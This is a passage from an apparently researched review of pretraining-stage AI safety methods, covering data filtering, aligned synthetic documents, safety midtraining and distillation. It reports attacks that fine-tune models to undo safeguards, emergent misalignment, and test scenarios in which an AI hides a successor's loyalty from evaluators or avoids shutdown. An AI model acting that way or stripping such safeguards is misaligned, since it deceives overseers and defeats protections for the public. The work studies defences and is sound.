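The first column shows excellent protection. An ordinary model and SafeLM both exceeded 75% after the harmful examples, even though they also had their own SFT examples mixed in. SafeBeam lowered SafeLM's figure only to somewhat over 60%. The comparison with SafeLM isn't tightly controlled, because the two models differ in pretraining data and instruction tuning as well as in method, but the gap is too wide for these differences to matter much.

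Pretraining on verdicts contributed to this result. A model that learned verdicts only in SFT kept the habit just as well when trained on mathematics, but quickly lost it when trained on harmful examples. The habit lasted longer when the pretraining text also contained verdicts.

By this point, though, safety has gone into pretraining, SFT, the customer's own training data and the opening of every answer. This is about as complete a form of every-stage enforcement as anyone has tried at this scale, and the last two parts are necessary. When the customer controlled the fine-tuning, even training on school mathematics left the model giving unsafe answers to one in five harmful requests, and training on harmful examples left it no safer than the other models. Li and colleagues also tried adding a short hint to each verdict about how one segment leads to the next. This made the model harder to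 trick with clever prompts but did not prevent the damage when someone else controlled the fine-tuning.

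## Deep Ignorance: dangerous knowledge left out of pretraining

Training on school mathematics weakened the verdict-trained model's safety but taught it nothing about poisons or malware. The model already had the knowledge it needed to give harmful answers before this training.

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out in its post *Deep Ignorance* that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help in making one, even if it never refuses.

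Trained refusal and missing knowledge should respond differently to later stages. A model trained to refuse is still able to write the harmful answer, so a few weight updates on almost any data can be enough to make it do so. A model that lacks a fact can gain it in a later stage only if the data contains the fact, or enough related material for the model to work it out. Invoices and mathematics problems contain neither, so the number and order of such stages shouldn't matter. In the toy model of partial reversal, $b$ is low because the model lacks the ability, so harmless training has nothing to bring back. Deliberate training on the missing material, however, could teach it to the model.

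### Filtering out biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their filter first searches every training document for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents pass this search. A small classifier then checks the rest, because a word like "pathogen" appears in advice about covering your cough as well as in laboratory methods. Running the classifier took about 0.83% of the computing power used for training.

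The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. The weak version did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 5.0% of documents. Both versions must have removed a good deal of harmless biology, and the team chose to remove too much rather than too little.

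Deep Ignorance trained every model on 550 billion tokens, without instruction tuning. The filtered models were therefore never trained to refuse requests, and any difference between them and the unfiltered model comes from their training data.

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions are harmless but serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%, and the unfiltered model scored about 50%. On a harder version that hides the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no apparent loss on general tests outside biology.

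### How much later training the filter withstood

The researchers then compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest safeguards developers can add after training. Circuit breaking trains a small set of extra weights to scramble the model's internal states when the text concerns the forbidden subject and leave them unchanged otherwise.

The clearest result on the question of stages comes from harmless fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on Wikipedia articles for about 12,000 steps, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores didn't change.

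They also attacked the models by training them on the scientific papers behind the word list. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the safeguards added after training did. But that is about 0.06% of the pretraining tokens, and O'Brien and colleagues agree that it isn't a lot. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such an attack costs less than $100 in computing time if the attacker already has the data.

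So the protection depends mostly on how hard the data is to get. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need. Maiwald and colleagues' own experiments cover the case where the attacker already has the data. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, with up to 3 billion weights. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, but training on the removed data restored it for about $80 even in the largest one.

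The original result is also disputed. *Deep Ignorance*'s checkpoints are public, and *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that a change to how the unfiltered model represents its weights takes little compute and gives it similar apparent resistance to tampering. The paper concludes that filtering itself may add little or no resistance. This seriously challenges the claim about deliberate attacks, but it doesn't affect the result with Wikipedia articles.

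### Finer filters

Removing whole documents is crude because a long, useful text may contain only one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. With both methods, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, which is encouraging for larger models, though 1.8 billion weights is still very small.

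They also compared token removal and document filtering with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. Restoring the largest model's medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. This 1.5-fold advantage is well below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The subjects, models and post-training methods all differ, so the advantage of filtering evidently depends a lot on the setup.

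*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further by mixing ordinary pretraining updates on the filtered text with updates that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a model with 1 billion weights trained this way then needed more than 20 times as many medical tokens as one trained with filtering alone.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A model can use information it never learned if that information is in its prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on the subject filtered out of pretraining. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A search tool could supply such text, so filtering gives little protection for anything that is easy to find online.

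Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts how a model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking did poorly even when the prompt contained the answer, and the combination held up better across the attacks than either safeguard alone. The researchers therefore argue for combining safeguards, which in this case means intervening at both the first stage of training and a later one. But none of the defences worked when the attacker fine-tuned the model first and then supplied the abstract.

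In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien calls filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. The experiments also tested text-only models of one size on one subject, using multiple-choice questions, which leaves out a lot that matters in practice.

### Toxic text that makes correction easier

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a reason not to leave abusive text out of pretraining, even if leaving out dangerous biology text is a good idea. They trained models with about 1 billion weights on some 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. The posts made up as much as 25% of the data, while the amount of clean text stayed the same.

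Their explanation starts from the fact that a model has to represent more concepts than its internal states have dimensions. Concepts therefore have to share directions. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

which is its overlap with the most similar other concept. A value of 0 means the concept has a direction to itself, and a value near 1 means that it almost coincides with something else. In tiny artificial models, the entanglement of a rare pattern dropped sharply as the researchers added more examples of it. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has seen little abuse stores the concept mixed up with unrelated ones, and pushing the model away from abuse damages those too.

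The results from the larger models are consistent with this, though the directly measured difference is small. Simple classifiers using the models' internal states recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. The 4chan text had a much larger effect on correction. The table shows toxicity scores on the ToxiGen test, from 0 to 100, where lower is better. Steering shifts some of the internal states away from the toxic direction while the model writes.

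| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

With the 4chan text, the model was more toxic before correction but less toxic after every kind of correction. Strong steering noticeably damaged the models' ability to predict ordinary text. Weak steering did little damage to the 4chan model and still left it less toxic than the clean model was after strong steering. Raising the share of 4chan text above about 10% made the steered model more toxic again.

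Li, Chen and colleagues didn't fine-tune the corrected models further, so they didn't measure how much of the correction later training would undo. In the toy model of partial reversal, the 4chan model has a higher $b$ and a lower $s$. With the DPO figures, it stays less toxic than the clean model only if later training undoes less than about 58% of the correction. A developer who keeps control of the weights could therefore reasonably include some toxic text, but one who releases them might regret it. Steering is even easier to undo, because anyone who runs an open model can leave it out.

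### Technical knowledge and toxic style

O'Brien and colleagues think the two results differ in kind because toxicity is a propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way, rather than a body of technical knowledge. A model can be abusive using ordinary words that appear throughout its training data. Removing toxic posts leaves it able to write abuse but worse at recognising it. Technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a model that wasn't trained on them can't produce it by accident.

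They call this speculation, but it accounts for most of the evidence. It fits the timing study, in which the model trained only on safe text never clearly did best. O'Brien and colleagues also tested SafeLM's models and found that the filtered versions weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. SafeLM's filter targeted harmful content in general, much of which is closer to a propensity than to a body of facts.

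The two results could still conflict over refusals, since a developer may want a model to refuse questions about a subject it knows nothing about instead of inventing an answer. Rathi and Radford taught their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in refusals of other questions. The model trained without medical documents learned the task badly, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

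Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which doesn't help with abuse because it uses familiar words. In support of this, their filtered models separated medicine from other subjects about as well as the unfiltered one did, but had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease. So ignorance of a subject doesn't have to make refusal training harder, but it may when the developer removes whole documents, as *Deep Ignorance* did.

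*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) rejects filtering even for technical knowledge, because dangerous and harmless science share too many words and ideas to separate. It proposes putting a special token before hazardous sentences and training on them anyway. This keeps the model useful to scientists, but the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, so safety again depends on later stages not removing the safeguard.

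### What developers filter

Large developers filter pretraining data for dangerous knowledge but publish little about it. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained models on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter cut accuracy above chance by a third, but the unfiltered model knew little to begin with. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose didn't drop significantly.

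Choosing the filter was difficult. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on artificial test documents, but when it was added as a second filtering step, the pretrained model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether later fine-tuning restores the knowledge.

According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight gpt-oss models with the filters it had built for GPT-4o, and roughly halved several biology datasets. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* reports that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, didn't reach the company's "High" level of biological or chemical capability even after OpenAI fine-tuned it to be dangerous. This is the right kind of test for an open model, but OpenAI published no comparison with an unfiltered version, so the filter's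 contribution is unknown. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

Some filters target material other than dangerous knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content from pretraining, and leaves filters for individual harms to future models.

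Filtering also gives everyone the same model, including virologists who need the knowledge that was filtered out. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, worked with Anthropic on an alternative called GRAM. It gives each sensitive subject its own group of extra neurons, which do most of the learning from text on that subject. The developer can later delete the group for the public and keep it for vetted users. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deletion removed knowledge and resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well as filtering. When half the training text had no subject labels, deletion removed knowledge better than filtering did, because a filter lets all unlabelled text through. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used GRAM in any production Claude model and isn't sure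 it ever will.

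## Safety added at the end of base-model training

Safety pretraining and data filtering normally require training a new base model. It takes less work to start with a finished or nearly finished base model and add safety text to the last part of its next-token training, just before instruction tuning. This part includes midtraining and any short stage between midtraining and SFT. If adding safety text this late works about as well as adding it early, a developer can try several data mixtures on one base model instead of pretraining a new model for each.

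Korbak and colleagues found that "good" and "bad" markers protected very small models less well when added late, which is a reason to doubt that adding safety at the end of base-model training works well. Newer studies test this in models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and their results differ on how much it helps.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) studied whether a model in the role of an AI assistant would deceive its developers, seek power or resist being shut down, whereas most of the earlier experiments studied refusals. The web has a lot of text about AI systems that do these things, from science fiction to research papers. Pretraining teaches a model how characters of a given kind usually behave, so a model in the role of an AI might behave like the AIs it has read about. The researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

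The study compared models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model was trained on ordinary text. For another, a keyword filter removed most text about AI, along with text about other intelligent beings that behave badly. Other web text replaced the 9.3% of pretraining data that the filter flagged.

The remaining models got ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their tokens. In these documents, an AI system faces a high-stakes choice between a responsible option and a harmful one. In the "aligned" version, it takes the responsible option and the document explains why it avoided the harmful one. In the "misaligned" version, it takes the harmful option. Other language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters and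 stories.

### The two-choice test

Each of the 4,174 test questions describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor. It can give the successor the goals the developers specified, or make the successor loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. The bad action always has some attraction, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. The score is how often the model picks the bad action, so lower is better.

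Small models often pick whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked every question in four wordings and with the options in both orders. Averaged over both orders, a model with no preference between good and bad actions scores 50%, even if it favors one position. For example, a model that picks the first option 90% of the time regardless of content will choose the bad action 90% of the time when that action comes first and 10% when it comes second.

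Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published texts on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, essays and podcasts, the team generated on average about 2,800 matching documents of each version. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
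|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Misaligned documents added | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Aligned documents added | 9.2% | 5.9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. Doing both gave only a small further improvement, to 4.2% and 4.0%. The misaligned documents had a modest effect on the article questions and almost none on the textbook ones, which only weakly supports the idea that bad examples make models bad. The ordinary model's 45% is close to the 50% that a model with no preference would score, so it looks more like indifference than a strong tendency to misbehave.

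The result on the textbook questions shows that the models didn't just memorise answers. But one model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar risks, so this is a limited test of generalisation. GPT-5.2 chose the bad action less than 1% of the time when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when instructed to answer as a misaligned AI. A capable model can therefore identify the right answers, and a low rate of bad choices mainly means that a model predicts an AI assistant will choose well. It doesn't show what the model would do over a long task with real tools, which these small models couldn't attempt.

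Tice and colleagues also tried midtraining on public-domain fiction rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a happy and steadfast AI companion. These stories improved the scores far less than the targeted documents did. They suggest this is because most of a story's text is plot and scenery, or because small models can't apply a lesson from such a story to a dilemma about their own successor. The similarity between the targeted documents and the test may also explain much of the difference.

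### Moving the documents to the end

The team trained two more models from the ordinary one to test when the aligned documents have to be added. For the first, they mixed the documents into midtraining only. For the second, they left midtraining unchanged and added a final stage of 1 billion tokens, half aligned documents and half repeated midtraining data. Each model was trained on about 500 million tokens of aligned documents, roughly a tenth of the 5.5 billion used for the model that had them throughout.

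All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, using OLMo 3's data. The table shows results on the article questions. For the last column, a system prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Where the aligned documents went | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout training | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
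| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Final 1 billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Base models made fewer bad choices when they got the documents later in training, and almost none when they got them in the final stage. Post-training then undid some of this improvement. Without the prompt, the rate of bad choices rose by 4 points in the model that had the documents throughout and by 14 points in the one that had them last. The effect therefore lasted better with documents throughout, but that model also had ten times as many, so the comparison doesn't separate timing from quantity. With the prompt, the two models did equally well.

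The midtraining-only model's result is harder to explain. That model was trained on as many aligned documents as the final-stage model, yet without the prompt it did much worse after post-training. In midtraining the documents were spread thinly through 50 billion tokens, while in the final stage they made up half the text. Perhaps their effect lasts better when they are concentrated in a short stage, but the experiment doesn't test this.

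Tice and colleagues attribute the increases to a mismatch between OLMo 3's safety data and their own documents. The safety data mostly covers misuse, such as toxic language and dangerous requests, while their documents concern an AI that might deceive people or seek power. On this account, post-training weakened what the models had learned by adding a large amount of text that didn't cover deception or power-seeking. A developer could test this explanation by adding examples of both to SFT.

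The released OLMo 3 model with 7 billion weights also scored 15.2% without the prompt and 13.3% with it. OLMo 3 had roughly ten times as much pretraining, better midtraining data and a reinforcement learning stage, but it isn't known to have been trained on these documents. So the documents aren't the only way to get a low score on this test, and they might add less to a model that has had more training of other kinds.

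The effect of the misaligned documents depended on when they were used. When they were used throughout training, the post-trained model's rate without the prompt was 26.9%, better than the ordinary model's 34.9%. When they were used only in midtraining or the final stage, the rate rose to about 45%. The researchers compare the first result to the finding about 4chan posts, where a model trained on more abuse was easier to correct. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the same kind of document does harm when it is used only late in training.

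OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) followed up this work. It reportedly found that aligned documents improved behaviour in chat, especially early in reinforcement learning, but didn't bring broad improvements on tests of scheming by AI agents. In most settings, misaligned documents reportedly helped as much as aligned ones. If so, the documents may work mainly by making a model familiar with the idea of alignment, and the moral of each one may matter less than the researchers first thought.

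Adding the documents reduced capability somewhat. After post-training, the average over seven standard tests was 49% for the ordinary model, 45% for the model given aligned documents throughout, and 47% for each of the two models given them only from a late point in training. The largest drops were in the model that had them throughout, from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on questions about everyday physical situations. The model given misaligned documents throughout lost nearly as much, averaging 46%, so the cause is probably the extra synthetic text or a change in the order of the data rather than alignment itself. The team trained each model only once, so a difference of two points could easily be due to chance.

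### Further fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

The team also fine-tuned the post-trained models on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python problems. The models generally kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training. This is encouraging for the use of aligned documents, but the ordinary model didn't get worse either, so there was no damage for the documents to prevent. The result also contradicts Ji and colleagues' prediction that later training makes a model fall back towards what it learned in pretraining. An early draft of the work reported that kind of fallback in some models after less fine-tuning on similar data, so the outcome seems to depend on details of the training.

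A harsher test used emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly in general. The researchers fine-tuned four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports. They then asked the models open questions on unrelated subjects and used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers were coherent and misaligned.

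All four models became broadly misaligned after training on each of the three datasets, and no choice of pretraining text gave consistent protection. The model with aligned documents was pretrained on millions of documents about responsible AI, but training on a small set of bad investment tips was enough to overcome them. It then recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Scores on the two-choice test also got much worse.

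### The same text in a different order

A commenter on an early draft objected that the effect might depend on the documents' content and hardly at all on when the model read them. The commenter proposed leaving pretraining unchanged, fine-tuning the finished base model on the same documents, and then continuing with post-training and further fine-tuning, and saw a roughly even chance that the benefits would last about as well.

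The later version of the study comes close to this test. A model given the documents only in the final 1 billion tokens saw far fewer of them but finished only two points behind the model that had them throughout. On these questions, the objection looks largely right. The study included no runs with the documents added during or after SFT, so it doesn't show whether they have to come before instruction tuning.

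The order of training data seems to matter a great deal for refusals of harmful requests. *Similar Models Learn Differently* made six copies of an unfinished OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights, taken after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. Each copy then trained on a final 500 million tokens of a different kind: web text, web text with a different filter, writing about values and AI governance, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. The safety text described harmful situations, gave unsafe draft responses and then criticised or revised them.

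Every copy then had the same SFT, which included refusals, and the same DPO on general preference data with no safety aim. After SFT, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2%. A developer who tested them at this point would have seen no reason to prefer the safety copy. The researchers then measured erosion, the number of percentage points of refusal lost during the next stage:

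$$E = R_{\text{after SFT}} - R_{\text{after DPO}}$$

$R$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Erosion measures how well a model keeps its refusals, regardless of how many it started with. Lower numbers in the table are better. The last two rows come from an additional experiment in which two copies trained on the same two windows in opposite orders.

| Final text before SFT | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest, harmful requests |
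|---|---|---|---|
| No extra window | 21.6 | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| Web text | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 |
| Safety text | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 |
| Filtered web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety text, then filtered web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

The model kept far more of its refusals when it read the safety text last than when it read the same text first, which worked about as badly as reading none. Half a billion tokens of ordinary web text, a tiny amount by pretraining standards, were enough to remove the protection. This doesn't conflict with SafeLM's results, because SafeLM's safety data continued until the end of pretraining. But it suggests that developers shouldn't put safety text early in pretraining and then stop.

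Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. The team trained the web and safety copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task with no connection to safety. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the web copy's refusal rate fell 16.9 points, while the safety copy's fell 6.1. On a second arithmetic task, the drops were 18.2 and 10.5 points.

In the toy model of partial reversal, the two copies had almost the same ASR after SFT, $s$, but the next stage undid a smaller share of the safety copy's gain. The researchers don't know why. DPO changed the weights of both copies by about the same amount, so the safety copy wasn't simply harder to train. Learning stock refusals from its text doesn't fully explain the difference either, because the writing about values and governance contained more explicit refusal language but gave no consistent protection.

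Finishing on synthetic educational text also helped. After DPO, the copy trained this way refused harmful requests about as often as the safety copy, with no statistically significant difference. The benefit of educational text varied more between benchmarks, with a strong effect on XSTest and a weak one on AdvBench. Still, a lesson about photosynthesis contains no critique of unsafe drafts, so learning about harm can't fully explain the improvement.

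However, the safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier that judged whether the answers were harmful found at most a weak difference between the two copies. The safety copy had kept a general tendency to refuse, which is less useful than an ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A repeat with another small model, Pythia 1B, gave more encouraging results. Erosion was 25.3 points with web text and 10.5 with safety text, and both versions refused the same share of harmless requests.

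The size of the window relative to earlier training also mattered. The team added the same 500 million tokens at different points in OLMo 2's training, and the table shows how much less refusal the safety copy lost than the web copy at each point.

| Pretraining before the window | Window as a share of it | Refusal saved, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 |
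| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | 0.5 |

The middle figure varied so much between repeated runs that it could be zero. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that late safety text stops working on well-trained models, because there was also less damage to prevent. After DPO, the web copy made at 49 billion tokens refused about 57% of harmful requests, while the one made at 4 trillion tokens refused about 85%. Whatever the reason for the decline, a small amount of safety text had no useful effect on the model that most resembled a finished one.

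### Safety and ordinary reasoning in one format

*Safety Mid-Training* got much larger effects from less text. It trained finished Qwen3 base models on about 200 million tokens, built from 185,000 prompts, a quarter of them harmful.

The base model wrote most of its own training data. Each prompt came with a label, safe or unsafe, and a reference answer. The model first wrote a document under fixed headings, covering the goal, relevant knowledge, constraints, possible consequences, the best way to respond and how to check the facts. It then wrote a reasoning trace and an answer based on that document. The researchers used a larger model, Qwen3 32B, to judge the results and kept only those that were coherent and agreed with the reference answer and the label.

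The document uses the same headings for a mathematics problem as for a request for help stealing passwords. For the mathematics problem, it gives a method of solution as the best way to respond. For the password request, it describes the harm to the account's owner and suggests legitimate ways to recover an account. The hope is that later training on mathematics will exercise the habits of thought the model also uses to recognise harm, and so won't erase them.

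To test this, the researchers ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 10,000 general examples with no safety prompts. They also trained other copies of the model with text from SafeLM and the aligned documents of Tice and colleagues in the same training window. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
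| Base model | 30.4% | 34.1% | 25.4% |
| Safety midtraining | 8.4% | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| Base model, then general SFT | 26.3% | 13.6% | 11.6% |
| SafeLM text, then general SFT | 37.1% | 17.3% | 15.9% |
| Aligned documents, then general SFT | 28.0% | 14.5% | 18.0% |
| Safety midtraining, then general SFT | 11.2% | 7.6% | 5.1% |

Safety midtraining kept nearly all of its gain. The other two kinds of text gave no protection after general SFT and may have done slight harm. Both helped, however, when half the SFT examples concerned safety. The 8B model's ASR was then 5.0% with SafeLM's text and 4.6% with the aligned documents, compared with 12.6% for the base model and 3.4% for safety midtraining. Li and colleagues had found that their verdicts also needed support from SFT.

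One weakness of this comparison is that the model with safety midtraining wrote the reasoning for its own SFT examples in the format it had just learned, so SFT kept training it on that format even without harmful prompts. The base model wrote its own examples without having learned the format. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the SFT reasoning for both, the 4B model's average ASR was 9.4% with safety midtraining and 26.2% without, so the advantage doesn't depend on the model's own examples. But those averages cover three SFT mixtures, two of which contained safety prompts. The test is also weak because it used only ten thousand SFT examples, compared with about 2 million in OLMo 3's SFT.

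Safety midtraining also improved general ability. After general SFT, the 4B model averaged 74.9% on ordinary tests with safety midtraining and 59.4% without it. Three quarters of the midtraining prompts were harmless, many of them reasoning problems, so much of the gain probably has nothing to do with safety. The ASR stayed high when none of the prompts were harmful and fell to zero when all of them were, but over-refusal then rose sharply.

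The benefit also persisted through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the 4B models on 5,000 prompts that either included safety prompts or were entirely general. Leaving out the safety prompts lowered the ordinary model's final safety score by 13.2 points, compared with 1.4 points for the model with safety midtraining.

One control appears to show that the stage itself accounts for the difference in ASR. The researchers used the reasoning data from midtraining, without the documents, for SFT on the 4B base model. The ASR was 22.8%, the same as after standard SFT. When they used this data for midtraining, the ASR was 7.5%, and adding SFT afterwards lowered it to 5.4%.

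The 22.8% and the 7.5% are good evidence that the training method matters, but little evidence about the effect of position in the sequence. In both cases the data came directly after pretraining and nothing followed it, so the difference must come from how the team ran the training. Midtraining computed the loss on every token, including the prompts, and used its own settings. The records also had prompts, reasoning and answers in chat format, so this version of midtraining looks a lot like SFT. The Qwen3 data directly trained the model to answer harmful requests safely, which may be why 200 million tokens changed Qwen3 so much, while 500 million tokens of safety prose did nothing for OLMo 2 after 4 trillion tokens.

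Another project, *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), trains a model between pretraining and alignment training on documents derived from a model specification, a developer's written description of how its model should behave. *Similar Models Learn Differently* cites it as evidence that training at this stage can change how a model generalises from later alignment data.

### How much a late start captures

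The aligned documents allow a rough estimate of how much of the benefit a late start achieves, because the same kind of text was added early and late. The full benefit here is the drop in bad choices from the ordinary model to the model trained with the documents throughout. The table shows the share of that drop that each late start achieved after post-training.

| Documents used | Articles, no prompt | Articles, with prompt | Textbook, no prompt | Textbook, with prompt |
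|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midtraining only | 49% | 81% | 39% | 74% |
| Final 1 billion tokens | 91% | 100% | 85% | 93% |

Tice and colleagues write that midtraining alone captures most of the benefit. That is true with the prompt but not without it. The short final stage did well in every column. A developer training a model of about 7 billion weights who cares about this kind of test has little reason to start earlier.

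The same can't be said yet for refusals. *Safety Mid-Training* put all its competing texts into the same late window, so it compared their content, not their timing. In the order experiment on OLMo 2, late text worked better than early text that stopped, but no model was trained on safety text throughout. SafeLM is the best example of early safety training surviving harmless fine-tuning, but Sam and colleagues never started its mixture later than 60% of the way through pretraining. Nobody has put that mixture into only the last few billion tokens and repeated the mathematics test.

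## Passing built-in safety to another model by distillation

SafeLM kept most of its safety through later fine-tuning. A developer who wanted the same durability in a different model would normally have to pretrain it on safety text too. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained ordinary models to imitate SafeLM and tested whether the durability carried over.

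In distillation, one model, the student, learns to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers usually use it to give a smaller model most of a large model's abilities. Here the teacher had only 1.7 billion weights, while the students had up to 8 billion. The researchers wanted to copy only the teacher's lasting safety, which they call native safety.

### Correcting the student's own answers

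In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them. Researchers call this off-policy because the text doesn't come from the model being trained. A safe teacher nearly always refuses harmful requests, so the student mostly learns to continue a refusal and gets no practice at stopping after it has started a harmful answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary safety data.

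In on-policy distillation, the student, rather than the teacher, writes the answer to each prompt. At each position, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token, given the prompt and everything the student has written so far. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the student is three sentences into bomb instructions, the teacher's probabilities show what SafeLM, the teacher, would write next.

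The loss is

$$\ell_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_l \sum_v p_l(v)\,\log\frac{p_l(v)}{q_l(v)}\Big]$$

where $p_l(v)$ is the student's probability for token $v$ at position $l$, $q_l(v)$ is the teacher's, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the student's answers. The inner sum is a KL divergence. It is called the reverse KL because the student's distribution comes first. When the two models split text into tokens in the same way, the sum covers only the student's 16 most probable tokens at each position, rescaled to add up to 1.

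Suppose there are only two possible first tokens, "Sure" and "Sorry". The student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at this position is

$$0.8\,\log\frac{0.8}{0.1} + 0.2\,\log\frac{0.2}{0.9} \approx 1.66 - 0.30 = 1.36$$

If training moves the student to 0.3 and 0.7, the loss falls to about 0.15, and it reaches zero when the two distributions match.

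The order of the distributions matters when the teacher is nearly certain. If the teacher gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001, the reverse KL for the original student rises from 1.36 to about 5.0. The forward KL, which puts the teacher's distribution first, rises only from 1.15 to 1.6. Reverse KL therefore heavily penalises a student that is likely to write something the teacher almost never would.

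SafeLM's own safety text supplied the prompts: rewritten web pages, refusal dialogues and moral lessons. For each prompt the student wrote two answers of up to 256 tokens. The teacher was the base version of SafeLM, which had never learned to follow instructions, so Shang and colleagues added a second term to keep the student useful:

$$\ell = 0.7\,\ell_{\text{on}} + 0.3\,\ell_{\text{util}}$$

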